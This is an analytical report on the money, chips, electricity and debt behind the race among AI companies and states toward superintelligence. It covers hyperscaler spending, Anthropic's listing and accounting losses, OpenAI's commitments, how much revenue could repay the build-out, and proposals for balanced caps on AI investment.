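# Financial and resource limits on the race to superintelligence, and the case for balanced caps

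## The spending race and the idea of a shared limit

A few companies, most of them American, are competing to build ever more capable artificial intelligence, and the US and Chinese governments treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Some of the companies aim to build superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly surpasses the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The competition requires chips, buildings, electricity and, above all, money.

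The spending is usually measured by capital expenditure (capex), the money a company pays for long-lived assets, here mainly chips, data centers and power supply. In *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, published at the end of October 2026, Fortune reporter Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) totaled five companies' capex plans for the year at up to $828 billion. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion, Meta up to $145 billion, and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI, up to $88 billion. For comparison, the United States is spending roughly $1 trillion on defense this fiscal year.

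All of these except SpaceX are established hyperscalers, companies that run data centers on the largest scale. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that those four will spend nearly three times what they spent two years ago. The market researcher TrendForce tracks a wider group, which leaves out SpaceX but adds Oracle and four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu). It puts their combined spending at $957 billion for 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion for 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

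### How money becomes capability

Companies turn money into better AI through compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Cloud companies buy specialized chips, house them in data centers, and connect them to a power supply. AI developers use the chips for research experiments, training, and inference, which means running the finished models for customers. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips.

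One company often buys the chips and another trains the model. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power, according to *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI progress. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Renting is still expensive. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

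Because chips differ in speed, Epoch AI measures their combined capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip's value in these units is its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 has a peak rate about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes this as an imperfect proxy, because chips in use can perform differently from their specifications. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million were already running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

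H100-equivalents measure capacity. To measure the work done with it, researchers count FLOP: one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training gives a model's scale. Epoch AI puts the training of xAI's Grok 4 at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and finds that training compute for frontier language models (the most capable at a given time) has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula to turn FLOP into dollars:

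cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Take a chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a utilization of 25% and a price of $2 an hour, all close to values that Denain and Wu use. A run of Grok 4's size then needs roughly 560 million chip-hours and costs about $1.1 billion. With 200,000 chips it lasts a little under four months. (This shows how the units fit together; it is no estimate of what xAI actually paid.)

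Final training runs account for a small part of AI companies' research spending. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and Denain and Wu attribute only about a tenth of that to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the final runs took about 12% and 23%. Three companies are a small sample, though they differ considerably in size and business model. Companies also pay to serve customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

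Compute has grown faster than the money spent on it, because chips keep improving. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Konstantin Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), found that the performance of leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025. About half the increase came from more chips and half from better ones. Hardware cost and power demand each doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost an estimated $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts. If the trends held, the leading system of June 2030 would cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.

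Not all of this spending goes to the race to superintelligence. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest ran recommendation systems, image generators, smaller companies' models and other applications. The leading developers therefore have room to grow even if the total build-out slows. In a hypothetical example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

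### Ferguson's two races and nine constraints

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a working paper published in June by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two races. The first is between around five companies, though Ferguson writes that there may be only two and are at most a dozen. He compares them to the five mafia families of *The Godfather*, fighting over a new and potentially enormous market that no regulator controls. The second is between the United States, whose stated strategy is global AI dominance, and China. China is behind in advanced chips and in the performance of its best models, but not in electricity generation or in how fast it builds data centers.

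Ferguson thinks the rivalry between the states is more dangerous than the rivalry between the companies, and makes the latter worse. Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. If China feared falling decisively behind, it might try to take control of the island's chip industry while it still could.

Ferguson says neither race is meaningfully regulated, "so that the only constraints are financial and physical." The White House had by then asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and a presidential order signed the day Ferguson wrote asked companies only for voluntary reviews of powerful models before release. Yet the paper lists nine constraints, which cover more than that phrase suggests. Ferguson does not sort them, but they fall into four groups.

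| Group | Constraints on Ferguson's list |
|---|---|
| Technical | A possible loss of plasticity (a network's ability to keep learning new things); the supply of training data |
| Physical | Compute for inference; the number and capacity of advanced chip factories; the number of advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon; electricity and the pollution from generating it; elite engineers, electricians and other skilled workers |
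| Financial | The capacity of capital markets to fund up to $9 trillion of capex in five years |
| Political | Public backlash against an unregulated race and its data centers |

Skilled workers fit the physical group only loosely, but as with chip factories, money cannot immediately produce more of them. The political entry fits "financial and physical" least well, because voters and local governments can stop a project that already has its funding, chips and power.

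Ferguson openly states that the whole list also assumes chips will keep improving at their recent pace. Ferguson suggests that the computing power a dollar buys might double every 12 to 16 months. Epoch AI's figure is much lower, about 30% a year, or a doubling in a little over two and a half years. If Epoch AI is right, further growth in compute must rely more on extra spending than Ferguson's assumption implies, so the financial constraint matters more.

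The constraints also differ between the rivals. Ferguson lists electricity supply as an American problem. China has no access to the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes, so it cannot manufacture advanced chips cheaply and in quantity. Either shortage could change who leads without much affecting the overall pace.

The Bennett School (2026), a school of public policy at Cambridge, accepts that AI companies are intense rivals but calls it misleading to describe states as being in the same contest. It says the arms race metaphor actively harms countries other than the United States and China by reducing their interest in AI to choosing a side. The objection has some force, since companies do most of the building. Private industry held about 80% of the computing performance that Pilz and colleagues recorded in 2025. But governments can tax, license or forbid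 what companies build on their territory, and any limit covering both American and Chinese firms would need both governments' consent.

The value of a lead is also disputed. In a winner-takes-all race, most of the gain goes to whoever arrives first, so a competitor can justify almost any expense to avoid coming second. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the value of a lead depends on where the technology is heading. If progress leads to a superintelligence that can improve itself, even a narrow lead could be decisive. If AI stays "bounded and jagged", excellent at mathematics or coding but weak in judgment and running into limits for a time, being slightly ahead is worth far less. Spending doesn't show which description is right, because a company that merely feared the first outcome would spend much as it would if it were sure of it.

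### Limits that arise by themselves and limits that rivals agree on

Credit, chips and electricity can all run out, and these limits need no negotiation. There are early signs of a financial limit. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that four of the five big spenders had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, meaning their capital investments exceeded the cash from their operations. On October 30, the companies in the Nasdaq 100 stock index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel.

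Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the world's compute, they can keep quadrupling their own only if total capex more than doubles every year. Capex may be $1 trillion in 2027, so increases of that size would be feasible only if AI itself dramatically accelerated economic growth. Epoch AI also reports that growth in new capacity has already slowed, from roughly sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

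Even if spending on chips had frozen at its 2025 level, the world's stock of computing power would still grow. Buyers took about 13 million H100-equivalents that year, tripling the stock to 20 million. With chips improving by 30% a year for the same money, the frozen budget would buy about 17 million more in 2026 and 22 million in 2027. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would triple again in two years, compared with one year for the previous tripling. A shortage of money would therefore slow the race well before stopping it. It would also hit the competitors with the weakest finances first, and those that remained would not necessarily be the safest or most careful.

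Rivals could instead agree on a limit before scarcity imposes one. They would choose its level and starting date, and each would give up some growth it could still achieve, provided the others did the same. A balanced cap is an agreed limit on AI investment or scale that binds the main rivals together and is set so that none gains a decisive lead from it. No treaty or bill has that name. The term covers a range of proposals that differ in what they would limit (money, chips, electricity or the FLOP used in training) and how strictly.

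The definition excludes a company slowing down alone. It also excludes a country blocking chip exports to its rival, since such a block is meant to gain or keep a lead. Nor does it cover Ferguson's proposals for a binding agreement among the companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and for arms control between the United States and China to keep the most powerful models from spreading. Both proposals would govern who gets to use AI without limiting how much companies spend on building it.

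"Balanced" is the difficult word in the definition. In Pilz and colleagues' data, which cover only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, the United States had about 75% of computing performance and China had 15%. A freeze at those levels would preserve a five-to-one American lead. An equal ceiling for both countries, set at or above the American level, would let China catch up. Both arrangements treat the two countries alike in one sense, but China would have a reason to refuse the freeze and the United States would have a reason to refuse the equal ceiling.

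Whether the race to superintelligence should be limited depends partly on whether it will run out of resources first. If money or electricity runs out soon, the rivals would give up little by accepting a cap, and the cap would change little. If the resources last until someone builds superintelligence, only a deliberate limit could slow the race in time.

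## How the build-out is paid for and who bears the risk

Until recently, the largest hyperscalers paid for their data centers with cash from advertising, software and cloud services. That cash no longer covers the full cost at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which now raise part of the money from lenders or new shareholders. How long the spending can continue depends increasingly on these investors, who will also bear part of the losses if AI earns less than they expect.

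### Capital spending and the cash to cover it

Charles Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that the latest capital spending guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta totals $720 billion to $740 billion for 2026, up from about $640 billion in January. The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and must spend about as much again in the fourth to reach the low end of their guidance. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply, according to Morgan Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

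Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but the guidance so far includes no figures. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion that year.

Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after running costs but before investment. The table compares it with capex for January to September 2026, in billions of dollars. Most of the figures come from the research firm GlobalData, as reported in Kathy Gibson's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026). Meta's capex is Fitzgerald's figure, and the operating cash flows of Amazon and Meta are calculated from the other two columns.

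| Company | Capex | Operating cash flow | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 175.7 | 113.9 | −61.8 |
| Alphabet | 132.0 | 127.1 | −4.8 |
| Meta | about 86 | about 100 | 13.8 |

Amazon invested about $1.54 for every dollar its operations brought in. Microsoft is in the best position of the four, with free cash flow of $18.6 billion in its latest quarter, down 27% from a year earlier.

The full-year figures are less severe. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies together still had $62 billion left after capex in the twelve months to September, compared with $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon alone was $42 billion short, so the other three had roughly $105 billion left over. But these figures reflect the past year's average spending, and fourth-quarter spending will be well above that.

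The companies have also signed contracts for spending that has yet to happen. At the end of September Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Together these equal more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate. (They include energy and inventory, so not all of the money will count as capex.)

### Bonds and private credit

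Meta issued its first bond in August 2022, and by November 2026 it owed bondholders about $109 billion, according to Luis Rijo (2026) in *AI's debt bill*. Early that month it sold $15 billion of dollar notes with interest rates of up to 7.5%. A week later it sold €9 billion of bonds in six parts, at an average interest rate of 5.3%, or about €480 million a year. The last part runs until 2065 and pays 6.4% a year. Investors placed orders for €53 billion of the euro bonds, almost six times the amount on offer, so Meta could clearly have borrowed more.

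These loans last much longer than the chips they help to buy. Alphabet reports useful lives of six years for its servers and networking equipment and seven to forty years for its data centers. The servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter. If Meta's equipment lasts about as long, Meta will still be paying interest on much of this debt decades after it has scrapped the hardware. But Meta's whole business supports the debt, so bondholders would lose money only if advertising and the rest of the business together failed to cover it.

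Other companies have also borrowed. Alphabet sold a 100-year bond, and Amazon has borrowed in US dollars, Canadian dollars and Swiss francs. Oracle, which is smaller and has much less cash, raised $43 billion in debt and $5 billion in equity in its 2026 fiscal year. GlobalData reports that Oracle's capex more than tripled and its free cash flow was negative $5.4 billion.

Companies with less access to the bond market often turn to private credit, which means loans from investment funds that raise money from insurers, pension funds and wealthy individuals. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, estimated in its January 2026 bulletin *Financing the AI boom* that private credit funds had more than $200 billion in outstanding loans to AI-related companies. Borrowers and lenders negotiate the terms privately, so outsiders have trouble seeing who is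 exposed to whom.

Some of the riskiest borrowers are neoclouds, companies that borrow to buy AI chips and then rent them out. *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)* (Zitron, 2026), a polemic by a fierce critic of the industry, describes their revenues as tiny compared with their spending. Unlike Meta, a neocloud has no large older business that could repay its loans if demand for AI chips fell. Some neoclouds also rent their buildings from companies such as Core Scientific and Applied Digital, which borrow to construct the buildings and secure the power, so two sets of lenders rely on the same neocloud finding customers.

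### Leases and vehicles off the balance sheet

A company can also rent a data center that others build for it. The partners usually set up a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns a single project and borrows in its own name. If the tenant doesn't control the vehicle, accounting rules generally let it leave the vehicle's debt off its own balance sheet.

Meta has done this with data centers in Louisiana and Texas, which Fitzgerald reports will cost $41 billion. Meta has committed to supply 20% ($8.2 billion), and outside investors supply the other $32.8 billion. Meta will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. The large companies' capex guidance therefore understates what others are building for them.

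Meta announced the terms for the Louisiana project in October 2025. Funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, a private credit and investment firm, own 80% of it, and bond investors lent part of the money. Meta's first lease lasts only four years, with options to extend. Investors would hesitate to finance a giant rural building on a four-year lease, so Meta added a guarantee. If it leaves within the first 16 years of operation and the site is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta pays the difference, up to a limit. Meta can therefore leave early but keeps much of the risk that the building loses value. The investors bear any loss the guarantee does not cover, as well as the risk that Meta cannot pay.

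AI developers take on similar obligations when they rent computing power. As of its November filing, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $121.3 billion of that is for Google's cloud, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter and said that it cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year agreements. A long contract moves the risk of weak demand from the cloud company to the developer, but if the developer runs out of money, the cloud company is left with chips that no one is renting.

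### Suppliers as shareholders

Chipmakers and cloud companies also invest in the developers that buy from them. Alongside its stock market listing in November, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of shares to seven companies: Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026). Google also rents computing power to Anthropic and is one of its main competitors.

Critics call it circular financing when a chipmaker invests in a developer that buys its chips. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $1 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Investors who see only the sales could easily overestimate demand. The chipmaker also takes on more risk, because if the developer fails, it loses both a customer and its investment.

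Circular financing was fairly limited in Anthropic's case. The seven companies supplied about 22% of the $119.5 billion paid for shares, and they paid the same $83 a share as everyone else.

### Anthropic's listing and its $104 billion loss

Developers can also sell shares to the public. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. The offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and about $2 billion to existing shareholders who sold. With the $26.0 billion from suppliers, Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees.

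The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The IPO raised more money than any before it, passing the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June, though SpaceX had a higher valuation of $1.77 trillion. On the first day the price briefly reached $114.99, valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, then fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026). Anthropic's value moved by hundreds of billions of dollars within hours, and its new shareholders now bear such swings directly.

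Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of the loss is an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If the shares a lender could receive for a $1 billion note rise in value to $3 billion, the company owes something worth $3 billion. Under Anthropic's accounting method, it records the $2 billion increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. When the lender takes the shares, the debt disappears and the other shareholders own a smaller part of the business.

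This item accounted for $72.4 billion, or about 90%, of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026). Operations lost only $693 million and produced $3.9 billion in cash. In the third quarter, the net loss was $23.3 billion, again mostly from the notes, and the operating loss was $567 million, according to Beatrice Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The operating loss over the nine months was therefore about $1.3 billion, just over 1% of the $104 billion net loss.

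The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, goes further and calls the company profitable, since the lenders have in effect already converted their notes. He wrote this before the third-quarter loss came out. The commitments of $895.4 billion are a much better guide to Anthropic's financial risk than the net loss. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Adding the proceeds of the listing gives about $264 billion, or 30% of its commitments. The rest must come from revenue or further fundraising.

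### OpenAI's funding and commitments

OpenAI is still a private company. In March 2026 it reported a $122 billion funding round at a valuation of $852 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In November it raised more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The first report, Maria Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026), put the amount at $11 billion. Within a week, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put it at $15 billion, citing CNBC.

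The size of OpenAI's spending commitments is hard to determine. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and may count different kinds of spending. An announced total can also include options and early-stage agreements as well as firm orders, so a cloud company or lender that counts on the full amount takes the risk that OpenAI will spend less.

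Zitron reports that Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon have added more than $1 trillion to their backlogs (signed contracts for services not yet delivered) from OpenAI and Anthropic alone. All four companies rely on the same two customers, so investors who buy shares or bonds in all four may have spread their risk less than they think.

### How a fall in spending would spread

If investors came to expect much less from AI, developers could no longer raise money easily, so they would cut their orders for computing power and try to renegotiate long contracts. Neoclouds would lose the rent they need to repay their lenders. If several defaulted together, the lenders would seize their chips and have to sell them when few companies were buying, for much less than the lenders had assumed. The large cloud companies would also cut capital spending, and chipmakers, construction firms and power suppliers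 would then lose orders.

Insurers and pension funds have promised to make payments decades from now, so bonds that run to 2056 or 2065 suit them. Many also put money into private credit funds, and most pension funds own shares in the large technology companies. A single fund can so lose on its shares, bonds and private loans at once. Such losses would shrink households' retirement savings, and households that felt poorer would spend less.

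On October 15, 2026, South Korea's main share index fell 7.6%, with heavy losses at the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix. Gibson attributes the fall to doubts about AI investment and to persistent inflation in the United States. Two weeks later, Alphabet lost almost 13% of its market value, or $500 billion, in its worst trading day ever. Shareholders can suffer losses like these without anyone defaulting. Debt is more dangerous because a borrower that misses a payment can force its lenders to lend less to other borrowers.

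The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* of December 2025 cited forecasts of more than $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years, with about half of the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that deeper ties between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in share prices into losses on loans. A BIS bulletin noted that lenders charged AI companies about the same interest as other borrowers, although share prices implied exceptional growth. It concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were overestimating future profits.

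The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook Update* of January 2026 estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, combined with tighter credit, would lower global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. That would be a slowdown rather than a global recession. But the scenario was deliberately moderate, and lenders and shareholders have more at stake now because most of the borrowing and share sales of 2026 came after all three institutions wrote.

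### Which companies could absorb the losses

The largest spenders are very profitable and could survive an expensive mistake. Alphabet's net income was $26.5 billion in the third quarter, even after falling 24%. If it had spent half as much on capex from January to September, it would have had about $61 billion left over instead of a small deficit. With the same cut, Amazon would have had about $26 billion left over. If Meta paid 5.3% on all $109 billion of its bonds, the interest would be less than $6 billion a year, while its operations brought in about $100 billion in nine months. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts that the company could fund its plan, and the figures support that claim as long as investors tolerate negative free cash flow.

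Companies have also sold new shares. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion this way, and Meta raised $37.5 billion. The Miami Herald reported that Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's holding company, agreed to buy $10 billion of Alphabet's shares. Alphabet has stopped buying back its own stock as well. Money raised by selling shares never has to be repaid, so it makes a company safer for its lenders, but it leaves existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

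None of this protects the weaker companies. Neoclouds have large debts and little other income. Oracle has an established software business but is borrowing heavily while its free cash flow is negative. OpenAI depends on investors continuing to buy its shares at a high price. Anthropic is in between, with a small operating loss and a lot of cash, but it has promised to spend more than three times the cash it has. Whether it can keep that promise depends mostly on its revenue.

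Even the strong companies could not stop spending at once. Alphabet, for example, would still have $924 billion of purchase commitments if it changed its plans. Widespread defaults would not remove existing computing power. Lenders who seized a neocloud's chips would sell or rent them cheaply, most likely to companies that still had cash, including some of the leading AI developers.

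## What revenue would repay the spending

Investors will keep paying for data centers only while they expect AI to earn the money back, and Ferguson doubts that it will. He assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. At the top of that range, a 10% return would be $900 billion of profit a year, after energy and depreciation, so he infers that the companies would need $2.7 trillion of revenue a year. If they fell far short, he expects a drop in technology shares and possibly a recession.

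### Rebuilding the estimate

Ferguson doesn't explain how $900 billion of profit leads to $2.7 trillion of revenue, but a simple formula gives the same answer:

revenue = depreciation + running costs + return on capital

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years it is useful. If $9 trillion of assets last five years, their owners must recover $1.8 trillion a year to get their money back. Adding the 10% return gives $2.7 trillion. If the assets last only three years, the total is $3.9 trillion, and if they last eight, it is about $2.0 trillion.

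These totals leave out running costs. If $9 trillion of hardware needed as much power per dollar as xAI's Colossus (300 megawatts for $7 billion), it would draw nearly 390 gigawatts. Assuming it ran constantly and electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power would add about $270 billion a year, or a tenth, to the $2.7 trillion. Staff and repairs would add more.

The formula also treats the $9 trillion as if the companies spent it all on one day. Suppose instead that they spend $1.8 trillion at the start of each year for five years, and that investors want 10% a year on the value remaining after depreciation. The table shows the revenue the companies would need, in trillions of dollars a year before running costs.

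| Useful life | All assets bought at once | Staggered, third year | Staggered, fifth year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 8 years | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

If the assets last three years, the companies scrap the first chips before they buy the fourth year's, so they never have $9 trillion of working assets or need $3.9 trillion in revenue. But they need $2.2 trillion by the third year, almost twice as much as if the assets lasted eight years, and in the fifth year they have only $5.4 trillion of equipment to earn revenue with.

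Buildings last much longer than chips, which lowers the revenue needed to repay the spending. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other gear at around 80% of a data center's cost, compared with about 65% at Alphabet. If the equipment lasts five years and everything else lasts twenty, the revenue needed falls from $2.7 trillion to between $2.2 and $2.4 trillion.

The 10% return is a target, and missing it is less serious than failing to cover depreciation or running costs. A company that earns 4% disappoints its shareholders, who could have done better elsewhere. If it fails to recover depreciation, it loses part of what it invested. Switching the machines off makes sense only if revenue falls below running costs.

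At the bottom of Ferguson's range, $4 trillion of assets with a five-year life would need $1.2 trillion of revenue a year. The $4 trillion looks too low unless spending soon falls. It implies average spending of $800 billion a year, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027.

### How long chips keep their value

Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six years. If it buys $60 billion of servers, it reports a cost of $10 billion a year. If the servers turn out to be useful for only three years, the true cost is $20 billion a year, and Alphabet will have overstated its profit by $10 billion in each of those three years. The six-year assumption does not affect its cash.

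A chip can lose most of its value while still working perfectly, because newer chips do more for the same money. Epoch AI puts the improvement at about 30% a year. If rents fell exactly in line with that improvement, a chip would earn 46% of its original rent after three years, 27% after five and 12% after eight. Most of the loss would come early, whereas a company that deducts the same amount every year records the loss evenly.

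Actual rents seem to have held up better than that. As evidence of weak demand, *Dead Money* (Zitron, 2026) cites Jurien Timmer of the investment firm Fidelity, who said in September that rents for Nvidia's H100 and the older A100 were "flat to down". But better hardware alone should have cut the H100's rent by almost a quarter each year. If the rent is roughly flat, old chips are keeping their value unusually well, which supports the longer lives that companies use in their accounts. A shortage of computing power may explain the steady rents, in which case they could fall quickly once supply catches up.

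### What customers pay for AI now

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Together the two companies took in $27 billion, more than five times as much as in the same quarter of 2025. At that rate, they would take in $108 billion a year.

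Both companies prefer to report a run rate, which scales revenue from a short recent period up to a full year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, explains that Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the last 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12. Its run rate was $81 billion at the end of October, well above its annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is more up to date, but a single strong month can inflate it.

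OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September, although investors had heard about $70 billion a few weeks before. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), citing the Financial Times, attributes the gap to investors having raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI does not.

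Adding the cloud companies' revenue to this would count many dollars twice. Suppose a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $60 to run the model. The two companies report $160 in revenue between them, but the law firm paid only $100. Ehsan also notes that circular financing makes it hard to tell how much of the demand for Amazon's and Google's clouds would exist without their investments in Anthropic.

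This makes the cloud companies' results hard to interpret. Revenue at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, grew 39% to $46 billion in the third quarter, and Google's cloud revenue grew 103%, but Amazon doesn't disclose how much of its cloud revenue came from Anthropic. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure worldwide that quarter. Much of that pays for ordinary computing, and Anthropic is now one of the ten largest suppliers.

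A rough upper limit is still possible. Zitron reports that OpenAI and Anthropic account for 70–80% of all AI revenue and demand for compute. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter, and OpenAI's cannot have exceeded its total costs, which were about $21 billion before certain adjustments. If those $31 billion were 70% of the cloud companies' AI revenue, all other customers paid them about $13 billion. Together with the two developers' own revenue, that makes $40 billion a quarter, or $160 billion a year. (The estimate leaves out Chinese companies, as well as the extra advertising that Meta and Google sell because AI improves their targeting.)

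Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. If the equipment lasts five years and has to return 10% a year, this one year's purchases require about $220 billion of revenue a year, not counting running costs. Current AI revenue falls short of that even if a good part of the equipment is for other purposes. The shortfall is unsurprising because some of the equipment isn't running yet and the companies are building for customers they expect to have later.

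Whether AI revenue can repay the spending depends largely on how fast it grows. To reach the $2.3 trillion in the fifth year of the staggered example, it must rise about 15-fold from $160 billion, or 22-fold from $108 billion. That takes about four years if revenue doubles every year. If it grows by half every year, it takes about seven, and the owners will have scrapped the first chips by then.

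Even $2.3 trillion may be too little, because it covers only what the owners of the data centers need. Developers who rent from them also have to pay for researchers, sales staff and other expenses. Anthropic took in about $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter and still made a small operating loss. If all the capacity went to developers with similar costs, their customers would have to pay about $4 trillion. If revenue doubles each year, it would take about nine months longer to reach that figure than to reach $2.3 trillion.

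### The case that revenue will fall short

Pessimists have good evidence that demand for computing power depends on very few customers. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists signed contracts for AI compute, including $730 billion from OpenAI, $672 billion from Anthropic and $71 billion from Microsoft, the third-largest customer. The tally overstates firm orders because it takes contracts at face value and includes amounts that are only upper limits. Still, OpenAI's contracts equal about 18 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, and Anthropic's equal about ten.

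Zitron argues that "demand exceeds supply" means something quite different when two or three companies take nearly all the new capacity than when millions of customers do. He adds that OpenAI and Anthropic had received more than $217 billion in nine months, most of it from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. The argument fits OpenAI well. Its $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss in the third quarter exceeded its revenue, so investors' money covered more than half its costs.

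A developer can't easily cut its spending if its customers leave. By Tully's count, Anthropic has seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and it cannot cancel 70% of that amount. It must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, although AIStockWire notes that it can leave its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier seriously breaches them. Much of Anthropic's revenue, however, depends on how much customers use its models from month to month.

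Customers switch between AI developers. OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*, reports that the model's poor reception was at least partly responsible. Meanwhile, Google's newest model has gained market share, and Amazon has released an open model, which others can run themselves. Two months is a short period, but OpenAI had grown by almost 50% in the previous quarter, so one weak release may be enough to stop a leading developer's growth.

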